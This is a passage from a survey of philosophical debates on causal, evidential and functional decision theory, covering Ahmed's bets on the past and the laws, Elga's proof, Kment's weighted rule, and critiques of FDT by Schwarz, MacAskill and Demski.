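| The past, in microscopic detail | May differ slightly | Changes only if the predictor can detect the difference |
| The link between makeup and act | Same | Same |

None of this makes TwoBox's code return "take one box". But a different past could make the machine's arm malfunction at two o'clock, or lead the programmer to install OneBox in the morning. A predictor who reads only the code at noon would miss the malfunction but would find OneBox. So even if we know that the past would have been different, we can't tell what is in the opaque box until we know which part of the past has changed.

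### A bet on the past

In Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie is certain that determinism is true. Billy offers her a choice of two bets on P, the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, and the actual laws of nature together determine that she will now lower her hand. She accepts one bet by raising her hand and the other by lowering it.

| | P is true | P is false |
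|---|---|---|
| Suzie raises her hand | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Suzie lowers her hand | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

Nothing she does now can affect the state of the world in 10 million BC. Under CDT, the probability of P, call it p, is therefore the same for both acts:

- Raising: p × $10 − (1 − p) × $1 = $11p − $1
- Lowering: p × $1 − (1 − p) × $10 = $11p − $10

Under CDT, raising her hand is worth $9 more to Suzie than lowering it, for every value of p. But if she raises her hand, the past did not determine that she would lower it, so P is false and she loses $1. If she lowers her hand, P is true and she wins $1. She knows this in advance, and CDT still recommends the bet she is certain to lose. A bookmaker could take $1 from her this way as often as he liked.

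The trouble comes from the $10, which Suzie can't win because raising her hand is incompatible with P. Ahmed argues that a causal decision theorist can't simply exclude the two impossible results and compare losing $1 with winning $1. Suzie gives P some probability before she chooses, and holding the past fixed means giving it the same probability when she supposes that she raises her hand. On Lewis's account, only a miracle could keep P true if she raised her hand. Ahmed concludes that raising her hand amounts to betting that a law of nature will fail.

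The payoffs have the structure of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. The truth of P is worth $11 to Suzie whatever she does, which corresponds to the million, and raising her hand is worth another $9, which corresponds to the thousand. Ahmed thinks his case is stronger evidence against CDT than Newcomb's problem is. Many thoughtful people take both boxes even against a perfect predictor, but everyone he asked about Suzie, "in philosophy seminars and in pubs", preferred to lower the hand. Also, many sensible people believe in determinism, whereas a perfect predictor is science fiction.

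Schwarz is not persuaded, and argues in *Fixing the Past and the Laws* that the ancient state of the world is in effect a prediction that the agent will lower her hand. It would be good news if this prediction had been made, but she has no control over whether it was, and he is mildly inclined to think she should raise her hand.

He also suspects that the wording of the bet influences people. If P means that the past causes Suzie to lower her hand, she can make P false by raising it, and CDT then recommends lowering it. If Billy settles the bet by watching what she does, the payoff depends on her hand and not on ancient history, so CDT again recommends lowering it. CDT recommends raising it only when the payoff depends on the ancient state. People's confidence that raising it is wrong may come partly from the first two versions, which makes Ahmed's survey weaker evidence than it appears.

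### A bet on the laws

Schwarz finds Ahmed's other case, from *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample* (2013), much harder to dismiss. An agent has strong evidence for a deterministic theory of the laws, D. She raises her hand to affirm D or keeps it down to deny D, and she cares only about telling the truth. It seems obvious that she should affirm D. But Lewis's counterfactuals give these results:

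| How things actually are | If she affirmed D | If she denied D |
|---|---|---|
| D is true and she affirms it | She would be right | She would be right, because of a miracle |
| D is true and she denies it | She would be wrong, because of a miracle | She would be wrong |
| D is false whatever she does | She would be wrong | She would be right |

Denying D is never worse than affirming it, and it is better in the last row. If she gives that row any positive probability, CDT recommends denying D, even if she is 99% sure of the theory.

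McNamara repeats Dorr's example of how strange these counterfactuals can be. Frank has spent his career defending a true deterministic law. On Lewis's account, if someone had put a glass of water on his lectern, Frank's whole career would have been devoted to a mistake. Dorr's own account avoids this by holding the laws fixed, and it gives the right advice about affirming D. However, Kment (2023), in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, constructs a similar bet whose result depends only on the laws, and there Dorr's account leads CDT to recommend the losing side.

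Ahmed argued that CDT could escape only through a change that implies incompatibilism, the view that nobody acts freely if determinism is true. Joyce's 2016 reply was close to this. According to Kment, Joyce held that an agent whose act is already settled has no real choice, so she should compare her options on the assumption that her act is not settled. Kment objects with another pair of bets. A bet on determinism pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing otherwise. A bet against it loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and pays $1 otherwise. By Joyce's reasoning, even someone almost certain of determinism should ignore that possibility and bet against it, risking $1,000,000 to win $1.

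### Elga's proof

These replies each concern a particular version of CDT. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, asks whether any version could work. He points out that EDT and the main versions of CDT rate acts by the same kind of sum,

U(a) = Σ P_a(w) × v(w),

where w ranges over possible worlds, v(w) is the value of w, and P_a(w) is the probability of w on the supposition that the agent performs a. The theories differ only in how they get from her ordinary probabilities to P_a.

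Elga pairs the bet on the laws with a case he calls "Newcomb on the past". Let H be a proposition about the state of the world at the start of 1900 which, together with D, entails that the agent now raises her hand. She gets a large prize if H is true and a small one if she keeps her hand down. H plays the part of a forecast of one-boxing, and keeping her hand down corresponds to taking both boxes. A causal decision theorist wants her to raise her hand in the bet on the laws and keep it down in the Newcomb problem. Elga proves that no way of supposing an act gives both results. Write R for raising her hand and K for keeping it down:

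1. In the bet, raising is better only if D is more likely to be true supposing R than false supposing K. So P_R(D) > P_K(not D).
2. In the Newcomb problem, keeping her hand down is better for all sizes of the two prizes only if H is at least as likely supposing K as supposing R. So P_R(H) ≤ P_K(H).
3. If she raises her hand and D is true, H is true too. So P_R(D) ≤ P_R(H).
4. If she keeps her hand down and H is true, D must be false. So P_K(H) ≤ P_K(not D).

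Steps 2, 3 and 4 imply that P_R(D) is no greater than P_K(not D), which contradicts step 1.

The same reasoning shows that, even in a single problem, an agent who thinks D is more likely true than false can't hold both the past and the laws fixed. If she did, H and D would keep their ordinary probabilities whichever act she supposed. Step 2 would then hold automatically, and D could be no more probable than its negation. Elga finds difficulties with every way out and, as a causal decision theorist, wishes he did not have to choose between them.

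### Letting beliefs move with the prizes

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) accepts the proof but denies that it defeats CDT. She begins by treating the laws as a predictor. Given the exact initial conditions, D forecasts what the agent will do, and H is in effect a forecast that the agent will raise her hand. The agent can be confident of D and still have no idea what it forecasts, because she doesn't know the initial conditions.

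An agent who leans towards an act grows more confident that the predictor foresaw it, like the traveller who meets Death in Damascus. Her inclinations depend partly on the prizes, so if two problems offer different prizes, she can start both with the same beliefs but hold different beliefs by the time she acts.

Fusco's example has two versions. An agent in Hoboken can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus, and she is 75% confident that a very good predictor foresaw her staying. In one version, the predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if he expected her to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if he expected her to go. The other version is a Newcomb problem. The predictor has put $20 in her bank account if he expected her to stay, and she can collect another $5 in Secaucus whatever he expected. Her initial expected payoffs under CDT are:

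| | If she stays | If she goes |
|---|---|---|
| Money left where the predictor expects her | 0.75 × $10 = $7.50 | 0.25 × $15 = $3.75 |
| Newcomb version | 0.75 × $20 = $15 | 0.75 × $20 + $5 = $20 |

When the money is already in one of the two towns, she leans towards staying, grows more confident that it is in Hoboken, and stays. In the Newcomb version, she leans towards going, grows less confident of the $20, and goes. Fusco argues that the same can happen in Elga's pair. An agent may settle on raising her hand in the bet and end up confident of H, but settle on keeping it down in the Newcomb problem and end up confident that H is false. Steps 1 and 2 of the proof would then concern different probabilities, so they would not conflict.

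Elga could reply that the agent faces both problems at once. Fusco answers that the prizes must then be added, and the combined problem need not be a Newcomb problem. If keeping her hand down brings a sure $1,000 but a correct bet on D brings $2,000, keeping it down is no longer better in every case. The causal decision theorist's commitment to two-boxing therefore doesn't apply.

In this reply, the forecast stays fixed when the agent compares two acts, and only her opinion of it changes as she deliberates. That works in New Jersey, where CDT favours staying in one version and going in the other even at her initial 75%. The bet on the laws is harder, because if she holds H fixed there, as its date of 1900 suggests she should, steps 2, 3 and 4 apply to any beliefs she could reach, and affirming D is never better than denying it. So she has to let H vary with the supposed act in the bet but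 hold it fixed in the Newcomb problem. Fusco declines to say whether the past or the laws would have been different if the agent had acted otherwise, and thinks practical advice need not depend on the answer, but in the bet on the laws the advice does depend on it.

McNamara accepts that what we hold fixed can change from one problem to another, and argues that it depends on the question at issue. When an agent is deciding whether to affirm D, the question is whether D is true, so the nearest world in which she denies D should be one where D has the same truth value as in ours. If D is true, she would have been wrong to deny it. Elga had mentioned this kind of approach and said that its main difficulty is specifying what an agent should hold fixed in each problem, especially those that combine a bet on the laws with a Newcomb problem.

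### Kment's weighted rule

Kment thinks causal decision theorists have misunderstood why causation matters to choice. In his view, an agent should ask which option is best given the facts that her decision doesn't affect. If she is certain of such a fact, she should stay certain of it whichever option she supposes she takes. Suzie is certain that the past and the laws rule out her raising her hand while P is true. So when she supposes that she raises it, she should also suppose that P is false and expect to lose $1.

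Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, had proposed a more limited repair. As Kment describes it, an agent ignores any outcome that she is certain an act could bring about only by breaking the laws. This rule also leads Suzie to lower her hand, but Kment shows that it fails when a coin toss is added. Suppose someone tossed a coin yesterday with a 60% chance of tails. Raising her hand wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads, and lowering it wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Since heads would let her win with her hand raised without breaking the laws, the rule no longer excludes that outcome, and it recommends raising. But P is false if she raises her hand, so raising gives her only a 40% chance of winning, while lowering gives her a 60% chance. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, also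 doubts that the repair preserves two-boxing in every Newcomb problem.

On Kment's own rule, an agent evaluates each option on the assumption that the unaffected facts leave it open. He proves that this amounts to a mixture of the two older theories:

U(a) = k × V(a) + (1 − k) × C(a).

V(a) is the value of a under EDT, assuming the unaffected facts settle whether the agent performs a. C(a) is its value under CDT, assuming they don't. The weight k is the agent's credence that those facts settle this, given that they don't rule out a.

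This weight is usually smaller than her unconditional credence that the facts settle her choice. For example, in Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, she might think the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty. She might also give a 50% chance to the unaffected facts settling her choice, and think she is equally likely to take one box or two whether or not they settle it. One-boxing is open if the facts settle nothing (probability 1/2) or if they settle on one-boxing (probability 1/4). So the weight k for one-boxing is 1/4 divided by 3/4, or 1/3, and it is the same for two-boxing.

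| | Facts settle the choice (weight 1/3) | Facts leave it open (weight 2/3) | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $990,000 | $500,000 | $663,333 |
| Take both boxes | $11,000 | $501,000 | $337,667 |

She should take one box. With the other figures unchanged, the rule favours one-boxing whenever k exceeds 1/980, which requires a credence of only about 0.2% that the facts determine her choice. Kment presents the rule as giving the right answer in both Newcomb's problem and Ahmed's bets, but with these payoffs it recommends two-boxing only to agents who are almost certain that nothing has determined their choice.

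The rule also makes the values of the two acts jump suddenly. If she is certain that the past and the laws give one of the acts a 99.99% chance without determining her choice, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If she is certain that they determine it, the values are $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that her beliefs change just as abruptly. While both acts are open, learning that one-boxing is open gives her no evidence about what is in the box. Once the past and the laws determine her choice, one-boxing is open only if she will one-box, so learning that it is open gives her strong evidence that the box is full. This explains the jump, but it doesn't show why a remaining 0.01% chance should matter so much to what she ought to do.

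An agent who is certain that the unaffected facts settle her choice will follow EDT in every problem, including the smoking lesion.

Kment's rule can also tell an agent to deny a theory that she thinks is probably true. Suppose she gives these probabilities to three possibilities:

- D is true and the past determines that she will deny it: 60%
- D is true and the past determines that she will affirm it: 10%
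- D is false and the past leaves both acts open: 30%

She is 70% confident of D. But the past leaves affirming D open only in the last two cases, where the probability of D is 0.1/0.4, or 1/4. It leaves denying D open only in the first and third cases, where the probability that D is false is 0.3/0.9, or 1/3. She should therefore deny D. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, but it weakens his claim to have explained why we should bet on well-supported laws.

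If the facts leave the agent's choice open, Kment's rule holds both her makeup and the forecast fixed, as CDT does. If the facts settle her choice, her estimates of both depend on which option she supposes she takes, because she doesn't know which makeup she has. Someone who knew her own makeup well enough to deduce her act would be in TwoBox's position. She would give zero probability to the other option being open, so the rule could not assign that option a value.

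## Functional decision theory and its critics, from 2017

Yudkowsky and Soares set out functional decision theory (FDT) in 2017. FDT lets an agent suppose something impossible, so it can give a value even to an option that Kment's rule cannot value. To answer the output question, the agent keeps her decision function, supposes that it returns something else, and lets every accurate prediction of it change to match.

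### One problem, two interventions

CDT and FDT both use Pearl's interventions, but on different variables. Yudkowsky and Soares write the two rules as follows:

CDT(P, G, x) = the a that maximises E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = the a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P is the agent's probability distribution, x is what she has observed (Obs), V is the value of the outcome, E is the probability-weighted average, and "do" marks an intervention. G is a graph whose arrows show which variables depend on which. Every arrow stands for a cause in CDT, but in FDT some stand for logical or mathematical dependence, and the graph includes a variable for the output of the agent's decision function. The expression FDT(P, G, x) appears on both sides of the second rule, but on the right it is only the name of that variable. The agent can set the variable to each value in turn without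 knowing its actual value.

For Newcomb's problem the two graphs have almost the same shape:

    CDT:  predisposition → act → payoff
          predisposition → prediction → opaque box → payoff

    FDT:  function's output → act → payoff
          function's output → prediction → opaque box → payoff

A CDT agent sets the act, which cuts the arrow that runs into it from her predisposition. She then recomputes whatever lies downstream of the act, and only the payoff does. An FDT agent sets the first variable in her graph, and both chains lie downstream of it. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, and with p for the CDT agent's probability that the opaque box is full, the results are:

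| | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|
| Variable the agent sets | Act | Output of her decision function |
| Chance of a full box, supposing one-boxing | p | 0.99 |
| Chance of a full box, supposing two-boxing | p | 0.01 |
| Value of one-boxing | p × $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| Value of two-boxing | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | $11,000 |

Soares and Levinstein put the difference in a slogan: "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action."

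An FDT agent who has done this calculation can foresee that she will take one box, so she is 99% sure that the million is there. Her confidence about the actual box does not lead her to take both instead, because it plays no part in the comparison. When she asks what would happen if she took both, she again changes the output of her function, and in the case she imagines the box is probably empty.

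Yudkowsky and Soares answer the dominance argument in the same way. Two-boxing earns $1,000 more in every column only if the contents of the box stay fixed while the act varies. If the match between prediction and output stays fixed, as in Nozick's second table, switching to two boxes usually makes the agent poorer. They argue that each way of building what-ifs has its own notion of dominance, so an appeal to dominance can't settle which way is right.

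### Two calculators

The prediction comes before the choice, so the arrow from the function's output to the prediction needs some defence. Yudkowsky and Soares defend it with the example of two calculators of different makes on opposite sides of the globe. Someone who sees one display 7336 for 6288 + 1048 can be fairly sure that the other will too, although neither affects the other. They say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each *subjunctively depends* on that function.

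Proponents of functional decision theory think an accurate prediction is related to a choice in the same way that two calculators' answers to the same sum are related. The predictor has some representation of the agent, such as a mental model, a set of notes or a computer simulation, and to the extent that this is accurate, it gives the same answer as the agent. An error in the representation weakens the dependence without removing it, just as a cosmic ray might occasionally make one calculator display the wrong number.

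Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down what the first calculator displays, she would have written something different had it displayed something different. Coincidental similarity doesn't count. Suppose the first calculator is pink and so is a calculator in Tokyo. If the scribe had bought a green one instead, the Tokyo calculator would still be pink. An FDT agent who varies her function's output also varies everything that subjunctively depends on it, and holds everything else fixed. She therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem but smokes in the smoking lesion case, because the cancer doesn't depend on a prediction of her decision.

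FDT and EDT come apart more clearly in a case that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Soares and Fallenstein. A woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A perfect predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true. He then sends her a letter if exactly one of these statements holds:

- The house has no termites, and she will pay him $1,000 on receiving the letter.
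- The house has termites, and she will not pay.

The letter explains all this, and she receives it. Under EDT she pays, because once the letter has come, paying is proof that there are no termites. But her decision function affects only whether she gets a letter, and has no bearing on the termites. If t is the probability of termites, her expected losses under FDT are:

- Paying whenever a letter comes: t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000
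- Refusing: t × $1,000,000

The FDT agent refuses to pay, as a CDT agent would, but the two disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. If the house has termites, the FDT agent thinks that no letter would have come had she paid. The CDT agent thinks that it would have come anyway, which implies that a perfect predictor would have made a mistake.

A function's output on given inputs can't depend on anything else, which limits how the graph can be drawn. Soares and Levinstein illustrate this with Murder Lesion, a case that Joyce had discussed. An assassin is deciding whether to shoot a despot. Hitting him is worth 10, missing him is worth −30 because the despot will retaliate against the country, and not shooting is worth 0. One person in five has a brain lesion that steadies the nerves but makes the hands shake, so people with it are more likely to shoot and always miss. Everyone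 else always hits.

It is tempting to draw an arrow from the lesion to the output of FDT. However, that output follows from its inputs by logic, so no lesion could alter it. The lesion can only alter which algorithm controls the assassin's hand. Soares and Levinstein therefore suppose that, with probability y, hard wiring settles the act whatever FDT's output may be, and that otherwise the hand obeys FDT. The value of the output "shoot" is then

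(1 − y) × (0.2 × −30 + 0.8 × 10) = 2 × (1 − y).

This is more than 0 unless hard wiring always determines the action, so the FDT agent shoots. People who shoot may still do worse on average than people who don't, because the lesion can hard-wire many of its carriers to shoot. But this is a comparison between people with different designs, and FDT's output is the same for all of them.

### Why not imagine another function?

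Yudkowsky and Soares call the alternative they rejected FDT′. Under FDT′, an agent considers decision functions other than her actual one, d, and makes the choice that the best of them would make. It seems possible for her to have any of these other functions, just as a programmer could install OneBox in place of TwoBox.

Let f₁ be a function that takes one box and f₂ a function that takes both, and suppose that the predictor has modelled d, the agent's actual decision function. The agent must decide what the forecast would be if she used f₁. One answer is that it would not change, since the predictor modelled d and not f₁. The box is then equally likely to be full whichever function she imagines using, so f₂ yields $1,000 more and d takes both boxes. A predictor who understands d foresees this and leaves the box empty. This assumption breaks the link between act and prediction, because f₁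 chooses the boxes while the forecast is still about d.

The other answer is that the forecast would change too. To get $990,000 for f₁ and $11,000 for f₂, the agent must suppose first that everyone who predicts d predicts as if d behaved like f₁, and then that they predict as if it behaved like f₂. But d has only one output in this problem, so at least one of these suppositions is again a counterpossible, because it gives d an output it can't have.

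| What the agent supposes | Value of f₁ | Value of f₂ | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She uses f₁ or f₂, and forecasts of d stay as they are | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | Yes |
| She uses f₁ or f₂, and forecasts of d change to match | $990,000 | $11,000 | Not in both cases |

Schwarz makes a related suggestion in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post based on his referee's report on the paper. He asks why the agent shouldn't suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A". Such agents exist, so the supposition is an ordinary one, even if they follow some theory other than FDT. He complains that Yudkowsky and Soares instead keep the agent certain that she follows FDT and never explain why.

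The case of distant twins suggests a reason. If we suppose that one twin is a different kind of agent, the other stays the same, but if we suppose that their shared function has a different output, both twins act differently.

Schwarz also denies that CDT involves impossible suppositions. Yudkowsky and Soares had compared the CDT agent's supposition to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 although 6288 + 1048 is still 7336. Schwarz answers that when he considers what would happen if someone took one box, he imagines a case in which that person's decision function returns one-boxing. If her actual function can return only two-boxing, she must compute a different function in the imagined case. This case is the first row of the table, and it is possible. The two sides can therefore agree that CDT's suppositions are coherent and still disagree about whether the forecast should stay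 fixed in them.

### Blackmail that has already arrived

The formulas for CDT and FDT also differ in how the agent uses what she sees. A CDT agent adds the observation to what she knows and compares acts from there. An FDT agent uses it only to pick which variable to set, because her function's output on seeing one thing is a different variable from its output on seeing another. (Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which she picks a whole policy at once, but they think this matters only in some problems with several agents.)

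The difference matters in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the forecast is about what the agent would do on seeing the million. An agent who sees it takes both boxes under CDT and EDT. Under FDT she varies her output on seeing a full box. If we assume that she would take both boxes on finding the million missing, the sums are:

- One-boxing on seeing the million: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
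- Two-boxing on seeing the million: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She takes one box. While looking at the million, she rates two-boxing by imagining a case in which it probably isn't there.

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to what they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it, and once the program is running, only a $1,000 payment from the victim can stop it. She doesn't want to harm herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts the victim will pay. The victim then receives a letter saying the program is running.

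Under CDT and EDT the victim pays, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. Under FDT she compares two outputs of her decision function on receiving such a letter. The blackmailer predicts the output perfectly, and so sends the letter and collects $1,000 if it is "pay", but never starts the program if it is "refuse".

Now let the blackmailer make mistakes, and let e be the chance that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay. Someone who would refuse then has an expected loss of e × $1,000,000:

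| Error rate e | Expected loss from refusing | Loss from paying | Under FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1,000 | Refuse |
| 0.09% | $900 | $1,000 | Refuse |
| 0.11% | $1,100 | $1,000 | Pay |

The advice changes from refusing to paying at an error rate of 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the agent should pay at the last rate, which they print as 0.011%. But at 0.011% the expected loss would be only $110, and refusing would still be better. The rate has to be 0.11% for their conclusion to follow.

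At the 0.09% rate, 9 out of 10,000 refusers receive a letter and lose $1,000,000 each, or $9 million in total. If all 10,000 would pay, they lose $10 million in total. But a refuser with a letter knows she is one of the nine who lose $1,000,000.

### Costs that the agent can see

Schwarz presses this point by lowering the price. A man has done something that would ruin him if it became public, and he can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the man is certain he will never be in such a position again. Schwarz thinks the man should obviously pay. He has already been blackmailed, so he can no longer choose to avoid it, even though it may be true that people who refuse are rarely blackmailed.

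One commenter correctly objected that an FDT agent would pay if the demand were small enough relative to the blackmailer's error rate. If ruin costs $1,000,000, the agent refuses to pay $1 only if fewer than one refuser in a million gets a demand by mistake. Schwarz replied that his example requires only that such a reliable blackmailer be possible. He also conceded that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

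The philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) presents a case with higher stakes, called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of the agent and put the bomb in Left if the simulation chose Right. The predictor left a note saying that she had predicted Right. The predictor's error rate is one in a trillion trillion. The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever predict her choices again.

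Under CDT and EDT, the agent takes Right and pays $100. Under FDT she takes Left, because if her function returned "Left", the simulation would have too, and there would almost certainly be no bomb. The expected cost of "Left" is the value of her life divided by 10²⁴, while "Right" costs about $100, so "Left" is the better output unless she values her life at more than $10²⁶. FDT violates a principle MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which he thinks any decision theory should satisfy. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of her situation and of the payoff of each act should choose the act with the highest payoff.

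Demski, replying to MacAskill, compares the objection to complaining about a good bet after losing it. As Bomb is described, an agent who would take Left almost certainly never sees a bomb, and Demski would judge her policy by the probabilities before she looked. The comparison is imperfect because the agent who sees the bomb, unlike a gambler who has already lost, still has a choice to make and can take Right.

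MacAskill doubts that earlier probabilities are the right standard. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since found that she prefers hummus, should choose hummus. Demski answers that the best policy by her earlier beliefs was to choose whichever she turned out to like, so she should still choose hummus. This shows that an agent can judge policies by her earlier beliefs without ignoring what she learns. But this reply doesn't help with Bomb, where the policy that was best beforehand requires her to burn.

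Another commenter noticed that the story doesn't say what the simulated agent saw. If the simulated agent saw no bomb in Left, the predictor didn't predict what the real agent would do on seeing one, even if it ran an exact copy of her program. Her choice on seeing a bomb then has no effect on the forecast, and she should take Right even under the updateless theory that preceded FDT. The argument for Left works only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb.

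MacAskill prefers to assess agents and acts separately. On his view, it might be best to be someone who takes Left and still be right to take Right. Gauthier's opponents held a similar view of useful dispositions. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* (2026) describes the dispute over such cases as an impasse in which neither side will give up its intuitions.

### Predictors that go by nationality or eye colour

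MacAskill next objects that a predictor needn't model the agent at all. She might know only where the agent comes from, and that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Or she might have painted the transparent box green, knowing that green is the agent's favourite colour. Few ways of forecasting a choice involve anything like running the agent's algorithm. MacAskill infers that FDT recommends two-boxing in most Newcomb problems, although the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to be a reason for adopting FDT.

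Soares and Levinstein accept the result in one such case. If 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and a blue-eyed FDT agent knows that the predictor looks only at eye colour, she takes both as well. Elsewhere in the same paper, they allow that Death may look up the traveller's location in an appointment book, and they hold that if she thinks the book is reliable, its contents depend on her decision function. But eye colour can be a reliable guide too, so reliability alone isn't enough to make a prediction depend on the function. They acknowledge that FDT needs a more general account of when this dependence holds.

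Demski suggests that even nationality might provide a weak link. Suppose that 10% of Scots grew up with a certain fairy tale, and that it explains why they take both boxes. If one such Scot chose differently, the others might too, though probably not enough of them to change a forecast about Scots in general. It therefore seems reasonable for FDT to recommend two-boxing when the predictor is this crude. MacAskill is right, however, that many people found one-boxing attractive without asking how the predictor worked.

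He also argues that no sharp line separates a predictor from a mere regularity. In one case, a physical process causes people to one-box and also causes money to appear in their boxes. Under FDT, they should take both boxes. In a second case, a person inspects the process and puts in the money when she sees that it will lead to one-boxing. Under FDT, people should presumably then take only one box. In a series of intermediate cases, the person understands less and less of what she is doing, and somewhere in the series a tiny difference must change FDT's advice.

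Demski replies that tiny differences change the advice under any theory that compares expected values, as when one option rises from just below another to just above it. In his example, though, the options are nearly equal at the point where the advice changes. In MacAskill's series, two-boxing is $1,000 better on one side of the line and, with a 99% accurate forecast, one-boxing is $979,000 better on the other. Soares and Levinstein have a general formula that softens the jump. It lets an agent be unsure which graph is correct and average over the candidates. If r is her credence that the forecast depends on her function, she should take one box when

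r × $979,000 > (1 − r) × $1,000,

that is, when r exceeds 1/980. Her valuations then change smoothly as r does. But this helps only if there is a fact about the dependence for her to be unsure of, and MacAskill doubts that there always is.

### Which systems compute the same function?

His doubt rests on a second pair of calculators, one ordinary and one from a foreign country. The foreign one differs only in that it shows a minus sign when the ordinary one doesn't, and omits it when the ordinary one shows it. If a minus sign marks negative numbers in that country too, the foreign calculator works out each sum and then reverses the sign of the answer. If it marks positive numbers there, the two calculators run the same algorithm and write the results differently. MacAskill thinks nothing about the machines themselves determines which description is right. If so, there is no fact about whether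 a predictor has run the agent's algorithm, and FDT gives no definite advice.

The example is weaker than the general worry because, under either description, both displays depend on the same sum. If the sum came out differently, both would change. FDT relies on that dependence and doesn't have to settle whether the algorithms are identical.

The general worry is that on most accounts of computation, a physical process runs very many algorithms at once, because one can match its states to the steps of a computation in many ways. MacAskill imagines that part of the American economy happens to match the steps of FDT. An agent who supposed that FDT gave a different output would then also have to suppose a different economy, even though the economy has nothing to do with her choice. Demski agrees that a satisfactory account must exclude such matches and adds that anyone who thinks minds are computations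 needs such an account anyway, though this doesn't solve the problem.

Even where two people clearly use the same function, the results can be odd. In Schwarz's Procreation case, a man knows that having children would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were "don't have children", he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. So under FDT he has children, even though he already exists and nothing he does now could change that.

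A commenter objected that the father can't have faced the same choice unless his own existence depended on it in the same way, and so on back through the generations. Schwarz answered that his example requires only some reason to believe that the choices were the same. This reply saves the example, because an agent who gives that belief enough weight will still act on it, and will therefore be willing to accept a miserable life because of a dependence that may not exist.

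### Where the graph comes from

Supposing that a fixed function returns a different output raises difficulties even when everyone agrees which systems compute it. A mathematician who supposes a falsehood in order to refute it accepts whatever follows, including contradictions. Schwarz points out that if FDT agents did the same, they would have to accept that the opaque box would be empty if FDT returned two-boxing, but also that it would hold a million, or a round square. The spurious proofs that trouble proof-based agents arise in a similar way. He adds that the agent will presumably stay certain of basic arithmetic while she supposes the false output. Since arithmetic implies that the function does not return that output, her probabilities will then break the ordinary rules of probability.

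Schwarz also asks what else changes when an agent supposes that FDT returns a different output. Suppose FDT actually returns B in one problem and B′ in another, and the agent supposes that it returns A in the first. If it might then also return something other than B′ in the second, she could choose an act in the first problem because of the advantages of a different act in the second. MacAskill thinks the changes would be far more drastic. The laws of nature rely on mathematics, so when he imagines the nearest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, he imagines one without atoms.

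The graph is meant to keep a false supposition from implying absurdities such as round squares and missing atoms. Yudkowsky and Soares first describe an operator that would update all of an agent's beliefs on the truth of a mathematical statement, even a false one. They don't know how to define it, so they use Pearl's "do" operator instead, which cuts the output off from whatever logically determines it and recomputes only what lies downstream. The absurdities then follow only if someone has drawn arrows to them. Whether the supposition extends to a second problem likewise depends on which arrows the graph contains.

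No general method yet exists for finding the arrows that represent subjunctive dependence. Pearl showed how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares have no counterpart for subjunctive ones. They call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT and are unsure whether Pearl's framework can solve it. An experimenter can put OneBox in the machine and see whether the predictor's forecast changes, but can't run the obvious experiment of making TwoBox return "take one box".

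MacAskill argues that the missing account makes FDT less a theory than a "promissory note". Demski points out that CDT also takes its causal graph as given. He suspects that a robot playing repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself would learn more easily that it controls the copy than that the two run on separate computers. He may be right about what the robot would come to believe. But a shared function would produce a long run of matching moves, and a mere correlation could too, so the robot couldn't work out from the record alone which arrow to draw in its graph.

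The choice of arrows in a graph can change what an agent should do. In a case of Andy Egan's that Soares and Levinstein discuss, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like to live in a world without them, but she is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press it, and she doesn't want to die. Soares and Levinstein think that being a psychopath consists in being disposed to do such things, so they draw an arrow from her function's output to whether she is one. She doesn't press the button on that graph. They also mention a graph modelled on Murder Lesion, in which psychopathy bypasses deliberation and controls some people's acts directly. Her function's output then makes no difference to whether she is a psychopath, and she presses the button if she thinks it unlikely enough that she is one.

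## Whether differently designed agents face the same problem, the debate since 2012

Functional decision theorists argue largely from how well agents do. As Schwarz describes their position, we should judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent, and one-boxers do better than two-boxers even when both boxes are transparent. But we learn little from comparing two agents' winnings unless both faced the same problem. A one-boxer and a two-boxer can be given the same description and face a predictor who follows the same rule, yet find different amounts in the opaque box.

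### The same rule or the same contents

Philosophers still debate the argument from wealth, which Lewis judged to end in a standoff. One-boxers point to their higher average winnings, and causal decision theorists answer that most one-boxers, unlike most two-boxers, had a million in front of them.

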